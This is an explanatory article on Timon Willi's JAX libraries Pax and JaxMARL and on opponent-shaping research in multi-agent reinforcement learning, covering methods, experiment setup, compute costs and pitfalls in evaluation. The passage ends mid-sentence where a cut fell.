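# Timon Willi's open-source tools for multi-agent research: Pax and JaxMARL

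## What Willi built and why the experiments needed faster simulators

Pax and JaxMARL are open-source libraries for experiments in which several artificial agents learn at the same time. Both use JAX, a Python system for numerical computing, and both can run the game as well as the learning on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. *Pax*, hosted by UCL DARK, a research group at University College London, is an experiment runner. The user picks a game and some agents, and Pax plays the agents against each other and trains them. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) is broader. The paper presents it as a collection of standard multi-agent games and learning algorithms, all in JAX, that lets researchers compare methods across many games quickly.

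Timon Willi worked on both as a doctoral student at Oxford under Jakob Foerster. Pax's current citation names Willi first, and the JaxMARL paper marks nine core contributors, Willi among them. The doctoral thesis, Willi's *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (2026), dates from March 2026 and covers research done between October 2021 and April 2025. One half concerns agents that influence each other's learning, and JaxMARL belongs to that half. (The other half is about the internal design of large neural networks and has little to do with either library.)

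### Why ordinary learners defect

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, to increase the total reward. For a single agent in a world of fixed rules, the best policy stays the same during training, but when several agents learn together, it changes for each agent because the others are part of its surroundings.

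How much trouble this causes depends on what the agents want. In a fully cooperative game they share one reward, and in a zero-sum game such as chess one player's gain is the other's loss. Pax is mainly for general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used (the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row):

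| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. But if both players defect, each gets −2, whereas each would get −1 if both cooperated. When the game is repeated and each player can see the other's past moves, players can avoid this outcome by punishing defection. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects against tit-for-tat gains one point in that round but loses points later, when tit-for-tat defects in return.

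Ordinary learning agents mostly fail to find this. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied what they called naive learners, which improve their own reward and ignore the fact that the other agents are learning too. If V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the reward agent 1 can expect when the two agents' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, agent 1 changes θ₁ slightly in the direction that raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. Agent 2 does the same with θ₂ and its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2. This happened even when the agents had exact gradients, meaning the true direction of improvement with no sampling noise, so more data would not have helped. They failed because each treated the other as fixed.

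### Learning to steer another learner

Opponent shaping drops that assumption. An agent shapes another learning agent when it acts to steer how that agent's behaviour changes through learning. The "opponent" need not be an enemy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), on which Willi shares first authorship with Akbir Khan and Newton Kwan, uses the term "co-players" for any other participants in the game.

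LOLA, the method Foerster and colleagues proposed, assumes that the co-player is about to take one naive learning step, Δθ₂, and maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Because that step depends on how agent 1 plays, LOLA can differentiate through it. It computes how a small change in θ₁ would alter the co-player's step and adds the effect to agent 1's update. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

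Lu and colleagues set out LOLA's limits when they proposed an alternative. LOLA looks only a step or so ahead. It needs second-order derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from samples of play. It also typically needs access to the co-player's learning algorithm, although Foerster and colleagues had already relaxed part of this requirement with a version that infers the co-player's parameters from its behaviour. And two LOLA agents each wrongly assume the other is a naive learner. The first research chapter of Willi's thesis tries to fix this inconsistency while keeping the second-order derivatives.

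Lu and colleagues instead got rid of the derivatives and let the agent learn to shape by trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, wraps one game around another. The inner game is, say, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the outer game, a single move consists of choosing a policy for one whole episode, that is, one play of the inner game from start to finish, and the reward for the move is whatever that episode earned. Training goes like this:

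1. The co-player starts afresh with new parameters.
2. The two agents play an episode. The co-player then updates itself by its own learning rule, and the shaping agent picks its policy for the next episode.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of episodes, which together make up one trial.
4. Only now do the shaping agent's own parameters change, in the direction that raises its total reward over the trial. A new trial begins with a new co-player.

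The shaping agent is called the meta-agent. Its score covers the whole trial, so it can lose early episodes if what the co-player learns from them benefits the meta-agent later. It doesn't need a model of how the co-player learns because it sees the results. Nothing in the procedure makes the meta-agent cooperate, however. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, and that reciprocity appears in the other training scheme, where two M-FOS agents learn to shape each other.

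### Where the time goes

This nesting takes a lot of computation. In the matrix games of Lu and colleagues (games that a payoff table fully describes), the policies went through 100 updates per trial, so the meta-agent updates only after 100 rounds of another agent's learning. A single trial is also a noisy measure of whether the shaping worked, so it makes sense to average over many. Suppose, for illustration, that each meta-agent update averages over 1,000 trials and that the meta-agent needs 1,000 updates. That comes to 100 million episodes, each with many steps.

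For matrix games, Lu and colleagues avoided part of this computation because the policies were small enough that they could calculate the expected reward directly, without playing anything out. That is not practical in more complex games. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid picking up coins, the agents have to play, and the naive learner trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from samples of play. The method used to update the meta-agent can multiply the computation further. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* allows either PPO or evolution strategies, which run separate trials for many randomly altered copies of a network and then move the network towards the copies that score better.

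The second episode of a trial cannot start until the co-player has learned from the first. But separate trials do not depend on each other, and neither do the altered copies in evolution strategies. The workload is therefore thousands of independent chains, each made of many small steps, which suits a GPU very well if the game itself can run on it.

Until recently, the game usually ran on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU. At every step, the program copied the agents' observations to the GPU, where the network picked the actions, then copied those back so that the CPU could advance the game. Willi contrasts this with supervised learning, where the whole training process typically stays on the GPU, and identifies communication between the two chips as a cause of slow training. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) estimates that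 simulation takes 50–90% of the elapsed time in typical reinforcement learning. Rutherford and colleagues say slow training is a bigger problem for multi-agent experiments than for most, because there are several agents to train and they need more experience to learn from.

JAX makes it possible to write the game in Python and still run it on the GPU beside the network. Four of its operations do most of the work in libraries of this kind:

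- `jit` compiles a Python function into fast code for the GPU or another accelerator, at the moment the program first needs it.
- `vmap` turns a function that handles one game into a function that handles a whole batch of games as a single operation. This is vectorisation.
- `pmap` spreads the work over several accelerators.
- `scan` (in full, `lax.scan`) runs a loop inside the compiled program, so that a 50-step episode does not have to return to Python after every step.

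Pax's introductory example uses `vmap` to batch several copies of a prisoner's dilemma and then `scan` to play out the episode. The design of the agents matters more for shaping, because the functions a Pax agent uses to choose actions and update itself also work with `jit`, `vmap` and `scan`. An experimenter can therefore compile the game together with the co-player's learning, which is part of the game for the meta-agent.

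PureJaxRL, an earlier single-agent library by Chris Lu and others, had already provided evidence that the approach works. It put both the game and the training on one GPU. Rutherford and colleagues report that it was 10 times faster than the older arrangement for one training run and 4,000 times faster with many runs vectorised. The first figure means that a single result arrives ten times sooner. The second measures how many more runs finish in a given time, which doesn't help somebody waiting for a single run. A shaping experiment can use both kinds of speedup. Cutting out the copying makes the chain of episodes within each trial run faster, while vectorisation allows more trials, more altered copies and more repeats with different random seeds.

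How much a game gains from moving to the GPU depends on how much computation each step took before. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compared training entirely on the GPU with two set-ups that kept the simulation on the CPU, across five tasks in running electricity systems. The gains were largest where the CPU had been doing heavy solver work at each step, and smallest where a step was mostly plain arithmetic. A round of the prisoner's dilemma takes about as little computation as a simulation step can, since the program only looks up a payoff. If the pattern carries over, moving such a game to the GPU should help more by letting thousands of copies run in parallel than by speeding up the game logic.

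The drawback of this approach is that someone has to rewrite each game. Karten and colleagues count JaxMARL and PureJaxRL among the hand-made rewrites that each took specialised engineering. That has changed a good deal since Willi and the others built their tools. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent translate a Pokémon battle simulator of more than 100,000 lines into JAX, which raised training speed from 681 to about 15 million steps per second. Checking the translation took more care than producing it. Small errors in a game's rules can pass unnoticed and still spoil training over thousands of steps, so the team tested each component separately and then confirmed that policies trained in one version performed equally well in the other.

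### Who did what

Willi's thesis includes a statement of contributions for each paper. These statements are Willi's own account, but they are the best evidence of which work was Willi's and which was done by the many co-authors. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* introduced Shaper, a simplified relative of M-FOS for larger games. Khan wrote the first version of Shaper in JAX and co-led the experiments and the writing. Willi helped develop the idea, implemented the architecture, and designed and ran the experiments in the grid worlds, where agents move around a board and collect resources before they interact. Kwan co-led the writing, the experiments and the development of those grid worlds.

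The grid worlds, later named STORM, are also Willi's main contribution to JaxMARL, a large joint project. Willi led their implementation in the library, building on earlier versions to which Khan and Alexandra Souly had contributed. Willi also joined design discussions and helped with benchmarking. Alexander Rutherford and Benjamin Ellis co-led the submission of the paper and much of the core development, including the programming interface. Matteo Gallici implemented a separate family of learning algorithms, and Lu led the project conceptually.

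Pax has no such statement, but it has two citations. The one for an early release, Khan, Willi and colleagues' *Pax: Multi-Agent Learning in JAX* (2022), lists Khan first and Willi second. The 2023 citation, subtitled "Scalable Opponent Shaping in JAX", lists Willi first and Khan second, and adds Foerster at the end. The order of names does not establish who wrote which parts of the code. The early release supported two main kinds of game, matrix games and the Coin Game. The current release adds STORM, versions for more than two players and several games from the literature on climate policy.

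## Running an opponent-shaping experiment in Pax

A Pax experiment has three parts. The environment is the game, and the agents are the players, each with its own learning rule. The runner plays the agents against each other, records what happens and controls when each one learns. UCL DARK introduces all three with a short repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Pax's full-size runners are modified versions of the same code.

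### The prisoner's dilemma example

The user first writes the payoff matrix as a list of four pairs: 2 points each if both players cooperate, 0 and 3 if only the second defects, 3 and 0 if only the first defects, and 1 each if both defect. Each payoff is three points higher than in the game Lu and colleagues used, so the incentives are the same.

Next, `vmap` batches the function that plays one round so that it runs on two copies of the game at once. The user has to specify which inputs differ between the copies. In this example, the random seeds and actions differ, while the payoffs are the same. Then `scan` plays 50 rounds, feeding the result of each round into the next, and returns all the observations, actions and rewards. To run two thousand copies instead of two, the user changes the number of copies and supplies a seed for each.

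The example also batches the agent's memory, but not its trained parameters, so each copy of the game has its own memory while all copies share one network. Each network update uses data from all the copies.

The runner in the example plays ten rounds, passes the record to the agent's update function, and does this ten times. The agent plays against itself, which UCL DARK admits isn't very meaningful. A real shaping experiment needs a second agent and a trial made up of multiple episodes. The example sets the number of "outer steps" to 1, so it has only one episode.

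The order of the payoff list needs checking. UCL DARK's command-line example lists the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the opposite order, from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In its notes for the early release, UCL DARK defines action 0 as defect and action 1 as cooperate, which matches the command-line order. If that numbering still holds, a list in the wrong order still gives a prisoner's dilemma, but with the labels swapped. An agent hard-coded to defect would actually cooperate, and a plot of the cooperation rate would show the defection rate.

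### Choosing a runner and a configuration

Pax has reinforcement-learning and evolutionary runners, and the user picks one with a setting (`rl` or `evo`). A reinforcement-learning runner is enough for a plain experiment in which two PPO agents learn side by side. The choice matters more for a meta-agent, because its score arrives only at the end of a trial, which can last tens of thousands of steps. A reinforcement-learning method then has to work out which actions were responsible for the total.

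Evolution strategies avoid this problem. Each altered copy of the network has parameters φ + σε, where φ stands for the meta-agent's current parameters, ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy gets a single score for its trials, so the method doesn't need to work out which action earned which reward. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) uses evolution strategies because they suit the long timescale of trials and are easy to run in parallel. Some direct evidence also supports this choice. In the STORM grid worlds, M-FOS did much worse when trained with PPO than with evolution strategies. The drawback is that a whole trial yields only one number per copy, so the method needs a great many trials.

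The rest of the set-up is in configuration files, which the user can edit or override from the command line. In an example from UCL DARK, the stored experiment `mfos_att_v_tabular` trains M-FOS against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The user names the experiment on the command line and overrides two settings, using `runner="evo"` to choose the evolutionary runner and `env_type="meta"` to choose the version of the game with trials. Before running it, the user must add their own account details for Weights & Biases, the logging service, to the configuration file. Pax saves the trained models in a local folder. To evaluate one, the user gives its path and switches on evaluation mode, and Pax loads the saved parameters into player 1.

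UCL DARK also uses the stored experiments as what it calls parity tests. The files record settings that worked and the outcome each experiment should produce, so developers can check that the code still reproduces old results after they change it. In one test, a PPO agent should learn to always cooperate against tit-for-tat and always defect against an unconditional cooperator. In another, a meta-agent trained by evolution strategies against a naive learner should end up extorting it by keeping it cooperating while taking more than an equal share. New users would benefit from running the first test before any experiment that needs a lot of compute.

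### Choosing the game

Matrix games are the natural place to start. Pax has infinite versions, with exactly calculated rewards, and finite versions, where agents learn from samples of play. But a matrix game oversimplifies cooperation by making it a single action. In most real situations an agent cooperates through a sequence of actions, none of which is cooperative by itself.

STORM builds such sequences into a matrix game. Two agents move around a grid that contains Cooperate coins and Defect coins. Each agent sees only a limited area in front of it and knows its own inventory but not the other's. An agent that picks up its first coin changes colour, which shows that it is ready to interact. Either agent can fire an "interact" beam at the area ahead, and if the beam catches a ready agent, the two play the matrix game.

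An agent's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are Cooperate coins, so an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. If it meets an agent with one coin of each kind, the probability of mutual cooperation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With the payoffs from the Pax example, weighting all four outcomes by their probabilities gives the first agent an average of 1.75 points and the second 1.0.

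After the interaction, both agents freeze for five steps, and each sees what the other was carrying. This gives a shaping agent its clearest look at its co-player's strategy. The agents then reappear in new places, the coins return to their squares, and play continues. The coins move to new random positions only when the episode ends. Because nobody scores until both agents hold a coin, a shaping agent has a reason to help its co-player learn the basics quickly.

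The design comes from Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games, but results in one do not automatically carry over to the other. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* lists the differences:

| | Melting Pot | STORM version |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 23×15 | 8×8 |
| Walls | Yes | No |
| Coin positions | Fixed | Random in each episode |
| Starting inventory | One coin of each kind | Empty |
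| What agents observe | Pixels | The grid itself |

The team could not use Melting Pot directly because it does not run as a vectorised JAX program. They used an 8×8 grid because computing limits prevented them from training the methods on anything larger. This grid has 64 squares, compared with Melting Pot's 345, so agents find coins and each other much sooner.

The other two rule changes, shuffling the coins and starting with an empty inventory, have more to do with what the game tests. When the coins' positions are fixed, an agent can learn a good route in training and do well without using memory during play. The team found signs of this in their own grid before they shuffled the coins. The empty inventory makes pure strategies easier. An agent that starts with one coin of each kind and then collects three Defect coins still cooperates 20% of the time, whereas an agent that starts with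 nothing defects fully after collecting one Defect coin.

Pax also has the Coin Game, although it turned out to have flaws as a test of shaping.

### Choosing the shaping agent

A meta-agent's parameters stay fixed during a trial, so it must keep anything it learns about a particular co-player in memory. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* distinguishes two kinds of memory. History covers events within the current episode, and an agent needs it to punish defection or reward cooperation. Context carries across the episodes of a trial and lets the agent track how learning changes the co-player.

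In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a meta-agent without memory has to play the same policy throughout the trial. If it favours rock, the co-player learns to play paper, and the meta-agent can't respond. Its best option is to play at random. A meta-agent with memory can let the co-player learn paper and then switch to scissors.

The three methods in the paper differ mainly in how they store this information:

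| | Design | History | Context | Parameters in STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Two recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | 29,024 |
| Good Shepherd | One network without memory | At most one step | No | 3,892 |
| Shaper | One recurrent network | Yes | Yes | 21,896 |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as memory. In M-FOS, the outer network takes past episodes as input and produces a vector that stays fixed during the next episode. The inner network takes that vector as an extra input, chooses the actions, and clears its hidden state when the episode ends. The original M-FOS used only the previous episode, but the team gave it all the earlier ones to make the comparison fairer.

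The Good Shepherd, which Jan Balaguer and others published at about the same time as M-FOS, is much simpler than M-FOS. It uses a single network without memory, whose parameters stay fixed during a trial and change only afterwards. The network gets one step of history if the game includes the last move in its observations, as repeated matrix games usually do.

Shaper also uses a single network, but a recurrent one whose hidden state persists across episodes and resets only when the trial ends. This state therefore holds both history and context, and the agent outputs only game actions, without a separate vector. Shaper is formally a special case of M-FOS, yet it scored higher in the STORM prisoner's dilemma. The team's explanation, a reasonable guess, is that M-FOS can represent equally good policies but its more complicated structure makes them harder for evolution strategies to find.

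### Shaper's training loop

Shaper's trials follow the same pattern as those of M-FOS, but with a single hidden state to keep track of:

1. At the start of a trial, the program sets Shaper's hidden state to zero and draws a new co-player.
2. Before each episode, it clears the co-player's memory but leaves Shaper's hidden state as it was. During the episode, Shaper's hidden state changes at every step.
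3. After each episode, the co-player updates its parameters, and the program adds Shaper's reward to the trial's total.
4. After the last of the E episodes, Shaper's parameters change in the direction that raises the total.

With evolution strategies, step 4 has to wait until all the altered copies have finished their trials. One such round is a generation. If J_e is Shaper's reward in episode e and φ its parameters, the objective is

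maximise over φ: 𝔼[J₁ + J₂ + … + J_E]

where the average is over the co-players Shaper might meet and the random events in the game. The co-player's reward does not appear anywhere, so shaping can lead to extortion as well as cooperation, a point that Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* also makes.

Batching complicates this loop. If the co-player learns from 50 copies of the game at once, its update depends on what happened in all of them. Shaper has a separate hidden state for each copy, so each state contains information from only one of the 50 games. If the copies went very differently, the co-player could change in a way that Shaper couldn't predict from any single hidden state.

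The remedy is to mix the hidden states. With B copies of the game, and h_j as the hidden state in copy j, the program calculates

h̃_j = λ · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_B)/B + (1 − λ) · h_j

and the network then computes its next hidden state from h̃_j and the new observation in copy j. The first term is the average over the batch. The second keeps some of what is particular to copy j, since the agent still has to know where it is standing. At λ = 0 the copies share nothing, and at λ = 1 they all carry the same memory into the next step. The formula mixes the states at every step, but the argument for it only requires mixing once per co-player update.

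The original M-FOS code did something like this, though the M-FOS paper doesn't discuss it. When *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* tested the averaging separately in matrix games, it made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference in the other cases, including both of Shaper's. A user starting with Shaper in a matrix game can therefore probably leave the averaging out. It might matter more where the copies of the game differ a lot, for example in their rewards, but the team left that to future work.

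Souly and colleagues extended the loop to games with three to five players. The co-players all update at the same time after each episode. If there are several shaping agents, they evolve as a group. The program creates many altered groups, each group plays against copies of the same co-players, and the most successful groups produce the next generation. Shaping agents never play with members of another group. The benefit of shaping shrank as the number of players grew, so anyone planning a larger game can expect a weaker effect and more computation.

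### What a run costs

The settings for Shaper in STORM are enough for a rough estimate of the cost. Each row multiplies the total by one more setting:

| Setting | Value | Game steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in an episode | 128 | 128 |
| Episodes in a trial | 500 | 64,000 |
| Batch size | 50 | 3.2 million |
| Altered copies of the network | 1,000 | 3.2 billion |
| Generations | 1,000 | 3.2 trillion |

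The team reports that training took about five days on eight GPUs. The program must therefore have run about 7.4 million steps a second, or a little over 900,000 per GPU, including the time spent learning. If each altered copy faces one co-player, the run includes 500 million co-player updates, each of which makes two passes through the data in eight portions.

A single environment running at 2,500 steps a second would need about 40 years. Nobody would run the experiment with only one copy of the game, though, and about 3,000 copies in parallel would match the GPUs' rate, before counting the time for the neural networks and their training.

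The program is fast because each step advances up to 50,000 games at once. Each generation took about 432 seconds and contained 64,000 steps that had to run in order. That is only about 150 steps a second, far slower than the single environment in the comparison. More GPUs would therefore allow more trials, but each added GPU would do less to shorten a generation.

These figures are estimates, and the batch size is the least certain of them. The paper defines it as the number of environments that run in parallel, and the table treats it that way. But Souly and colleagues list 2 parallel environments and 10 parallel opponents as separate settings. If the STORM run also used several opponents for each altered copy, and 50 counts only the environments, the true total is several times higher. Anyone budgeting from these figures should check both settings in Pax's configuration file for the experiment.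 The total also assumes that the five days covered all 1,000 generations.

A simpler game does not necessarily need fewer steps. The listed settings for Shaper in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma (100 episodes of 100 rounds, a batch of 100, 1,000 altered copies and 5,000 generations) come to 5 trillion steps, although each step takes far less work. Souly and colleagues ran much smaller experiments, with 200 million steps per generation compared with 3.2 billion for STORM, mostly because they used only 100 altered copies.

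An experiment also needs more than one run. Five days on eight GPUs is 40 GPU-days, so five random seeds would take 200. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd each needed about the same time as Shaper, so comparing all three with five seeds would take 600 GPU-days before any tuning. The team had 64 GPUs in machines of eight, enough for eight runs at a time. A group with a single GPU should probably stay with matrix games, or use a smaller population and shorter trials and accept noisier results.

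### The condition of the code

As of 28 July 2026, Pax's GitHub page showed no published releases, so there is no numbered version to cite or return to. UCL DARK aims to keep old results reproducible, but warns that its list of stored experiments is incomplete and that some configuration files may be out of date. Users have to install JAX themselves, in the version that matches their GPU software, before installing the other requirements.

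The PyPI package is a pre-release, 0.1.0b0, whose documentation does not list STORM. For STORM, it is safer to use the code from GitHub and record the exact commit, along with the versions of JAX and the other libraries. Because a STORM run takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to reproduce one of the stored matrix-game results first, and then try STORM with a small population for a few generations.

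## Checking that an agent has shaped its co-player

A meta-agent can finish a run with a high score without having shaped its co-player. It may just play the game well, or it may have stopped its co-player from learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* includes several comparisons that help distinguish these cases. The team trained each meta-agent, fixed its parameters and then scored it against naive learners not encountered in training, using 20 learners in the matrix games and 100 random seeds in the grid worlds.

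### Two baselines and three games

One baseline is a pair of naive learners that train together from scratch. If they cooperated, cooperation with a meta-agent would be little evidence of shaping. For the other baseline, the team took one agent from a fully trained pair, fixed its policy and trained a fresh naive learner against it. The fixed agent has experience of the game, as a meta-agent does, but its training never rewarded it for influencing a learner. If a meta-agent scores no higher than the fixed agent, its score may come from experience alone.

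The first number in each cell is the average score of the meta-agent (or the fixed agent), and the second is the co-player's. M-FOS here is the version trained with evolution strategies.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, per round | STORM prisoner's dilemma, per episode | Coin Game, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 | 4.6, −3.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 | 3.1, 2.3 |
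| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 | 5.4, −4.2 |
| Fixed agent and fresh learner | not reported | 6.3, 7.0 | 0.7, −0.3 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Shaper extorted its co-player. It scored close to 0, the most a player can get, while the co-player scored close to −3, the least. A player who always defects averages at least −2, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting every time. Shaper was exploiting the way its co-player learned, as M-FOS commonly does.

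The Coin Game result was also extortion. Two players move around a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around, and each owns the coins of one colour. Picking up any coin earns one point, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses two, so the pair's total falls by one. If both players pick up coins regardless of colour, they average zero.

Shaper scored 4.6 points, largely by making its co-player lose points, so the pair's total was only 1.3. M-FOS had the lowest score for itself of the three shaping methods in this game, but both players finished with positive scores, and their total of 5.4 was easily the highest.

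In STORM, Shaper raised both players' rewards to about four times what naive pairs earned. During roughly the first 20 episodes, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left mostly Cooperate coins for the co-player. The co-player then earned some reward by interacting with a cooperative inventory, so it learned to keep collecting Cooperate coins. Both players still ended up well short of full cooperation. Cooperate coins eventually made up about 40% of Shaper's inventory and 60% of the co-player's, compared with about 10% for independent learners.

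Shaping benefited the co-player in some games but not in others, so success at shaping doesn't measure cooperation. An experimenter who cares about cooperation needs to report both players' scores, and preferably how often each cooperated.

The team tested whether a naive learner could escape exploitation if it had longer to learn. They extended the trials until rewards settled, which took 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game and 1,000 in STORM. The co-player did not escape, and in the Coin Game its score fell further, to −4.8, while Shaper's rose to 5.2. In STORM both players' scores stayed at about 22.

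Scores vary a lot between seeds, which the averages don't show. Shaper's median score in the Coin Game was 3.5, barely above M-FOS's 3.2, so its lead in the table comes mostly from a minority of very good runs. In STORM, M-FOS averaged 15.5 but had a median of 10.5. The team gives a standard deviation of only 1.3 for that average. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so the 1.3 and the median can't both be right. The 1.3 may be a standard error (the uncertainty in the average), which would be much smaller than the spread between runs. Plotting every seed would be safer.

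### False positives in the Coin Game

Late in training, a newly created co-player faces a meta-agent that has already played the Coin Game many times. The team found that the meta-agent could hinder its co-player's training by reaching every coin first, which leaves the co-player almost no reward to learn from. The meta-agent can therefore get an excellent score by preventing its co-player from learning, without steering what it learns.

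The team's main remedy was an egocentric version of the game, in which each agent always sees itself at the centre of the grid. This let new learners become competent against experienced opponents. To test this, the team trained learners against a pre-trained agent and two greedy ones, and counted the coins each learner picked up. A learner passed if it picked up about as many as one trained against an opponent that stood still. This check is worth running before training a meta-agent on the Coin Game in Pax, since it needs only ordinary reinforcement learning.

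The Coin Game has another flaw, which egocentric views do not fix. The Good Shepherd has no memory, so it should be unable to punish a co-player for defecting earlier, yet it scored 5.4, more than Shaper. The team's explanation is that the current position often reveals what happened before. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players probably both went for a coin there and a new one appeared on top of them, so one of them was taking the other's coin. The position can otherwise arise only if everything starts on one square, which happens in about 0.1% of episodes.

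A memoryless agent is thus a useful control. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, scored 0.0 in this game, compared with 0.9 for Shaper and 0.8 for M-FOS, so the game requires memory. The evidence is less clear in the STORM prisoner's dilemma, where the Good Shepherd did slightly better than M-FOS, which has memory, and far better than naive pairs. Shaper's higher score suggests that memory helps in STORM, but an agent can evidently shape its co-player there without much of it.

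An agent can also do fairly well in the Coin Game without shaping its co-player. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as an agent's learning rule. Their method, DUOS, changes the agent's policy after every episode using only the agent's own experience. In Pax's version of the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five methods and beat a PPO naive learner. But the team found that the learned rule was almost identical to REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that does not account for the co-player's learning.

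The same team ran a more direct test in the prisoner's dilemma. By the end of a trial with DUOS, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the trials with DUOS's final policy held fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The final policy could not have produced the cooperation by itself, so the earlier changes in DUOS's behaviour must have mattered. This is stronger evidence than the fixed-agent baseline because it uses the shaping agent's own policy.

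The test can't be applied directly to Shaper, because its parameters are already fixed during a trial and its behaviour changes through its hidden state. A Pax user could approximate the test by saving the hidden state from the end of one trial and restoring it at the start of every episode in another.

### Testing what the memory does

The Shaper team tested context, the memory that lasts across episodes, by making the co-player stop learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. After that, the co-player can no longer be shaped, so the best response is to exploit its fixed policy. Shaper had not been trained on this situation, but it adapted. It defected against co-players that were defecting when they stopped learning and exploited those that were cooperating, averaging −0.8 per round. The comparison agent kept its old strategy and averaged −1.25.

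It is unclear which agent was used in that comparison. The results table lists Shaper without context, but the experiment's description and the plots refer to the Good Shepherd. Besides lacking context, the Good Shepherd has only one step of history (memory of events within an episode). If it was the agent used, the gap between the scores can't be attributed to context alone.

The other memory test used matching pennies. The team cleared Shaper's hidden state between episodes and varied the length of the episodes:

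| Rounds in an episode | Shaper | Shaper with its state cleared between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The labels conflict here as well, with the altered agent described as lacking context in the text but history in the tables. The text must be right, because clearing the state between episodes removes context but leaves memory within each episode intact. On that reading, Shaper can work out its co-player's current policy from scratch in each 100-round episode, but not in a two-round one. Short episodes are therefore a better test of whether an agent needs context, because in long ones history can substitute for it.

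### Unfamiliar partners

All these co-players were naive learners of the same kind as those in training. Willi acknowledges in the thesis that Shaper, though it doesn't need access to its co-player's internals, must learn beforehand how that co-player learns. The method therefore assumes either access to the real co-players during training or co-players at test time with "similar learning dynamics". LOLA avoids this requirement but needs access to the co-player's internals. Willi defends testing on naive learners as standard practice for isolating the effect of shaping, and lists other Shaper agents, other learning algorithms and humans as partners to test in future.

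The team did pair the finished meta-agents with each other in the STORM prisoner's dilemma. None of them updated its parameters, so this cross-play tests how well the policies get along. Each cell gives the row agent's reward per episode:

| | Against Shaper | Against Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.5 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| M-FOS | 5.1 | 1.4 | 16.3 |

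Shaper has the best row of results, and the team concludes that it found more robust policies, but its results depend heavily on its partner. Shaper and M-FOS together earned 12.4, barely more than the 11.1 that two naive learners earned. Two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing, the same as if they had never interacted.

Lee and colleagues later trained their own copies of Shaper and entered them in tournaments across five games. Shaper came first in matching pennies and the Coin Game and second overall, behind DUOS. But when each method played a copy of itself, Shaper came last of the five methods ranked. It did especially badly in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose out if neither swerves. Shaper had learned to drive straight on, which works against a naive learner that can learn to swerve, but not against another Shaper. The team suspects that training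 only against naive learners caused this. Playing a copy doesn't by itself explain the poor results, because Shaper did very well with its own copies in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by coordinating.

Their attempt to reproduce Shaper was only partly successful. In the prisoner's dilemma it scored 2.97, below their preset pass mark of 3.15, and one of three seeds passed. This doesn't contradict the original result, because they were testing whether Shaper could adapt to much shorter trials. They also found that the original team's configuration files did not match its paper. For the prisoner's dilemma, the files use 1,000 generations instead of the 5,000 listed in the paper, and a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's. Users comparing their results with the paper should therefore note which settings they used.

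### Later methods

Some later work tries to get from extortion to cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, proposed COALA-PG, which trains a single network with memory across episodes, as Shaper does, but uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution strategies. The difficulty is deciding how much credit an action deserves when the co-player learns from B copies of the game at once. An action in one copy affects the rest of that episode only in that copy. But it also affects the co-player's next update, and through it every copy afterwards. COALA-PG therefore gives each action the credit

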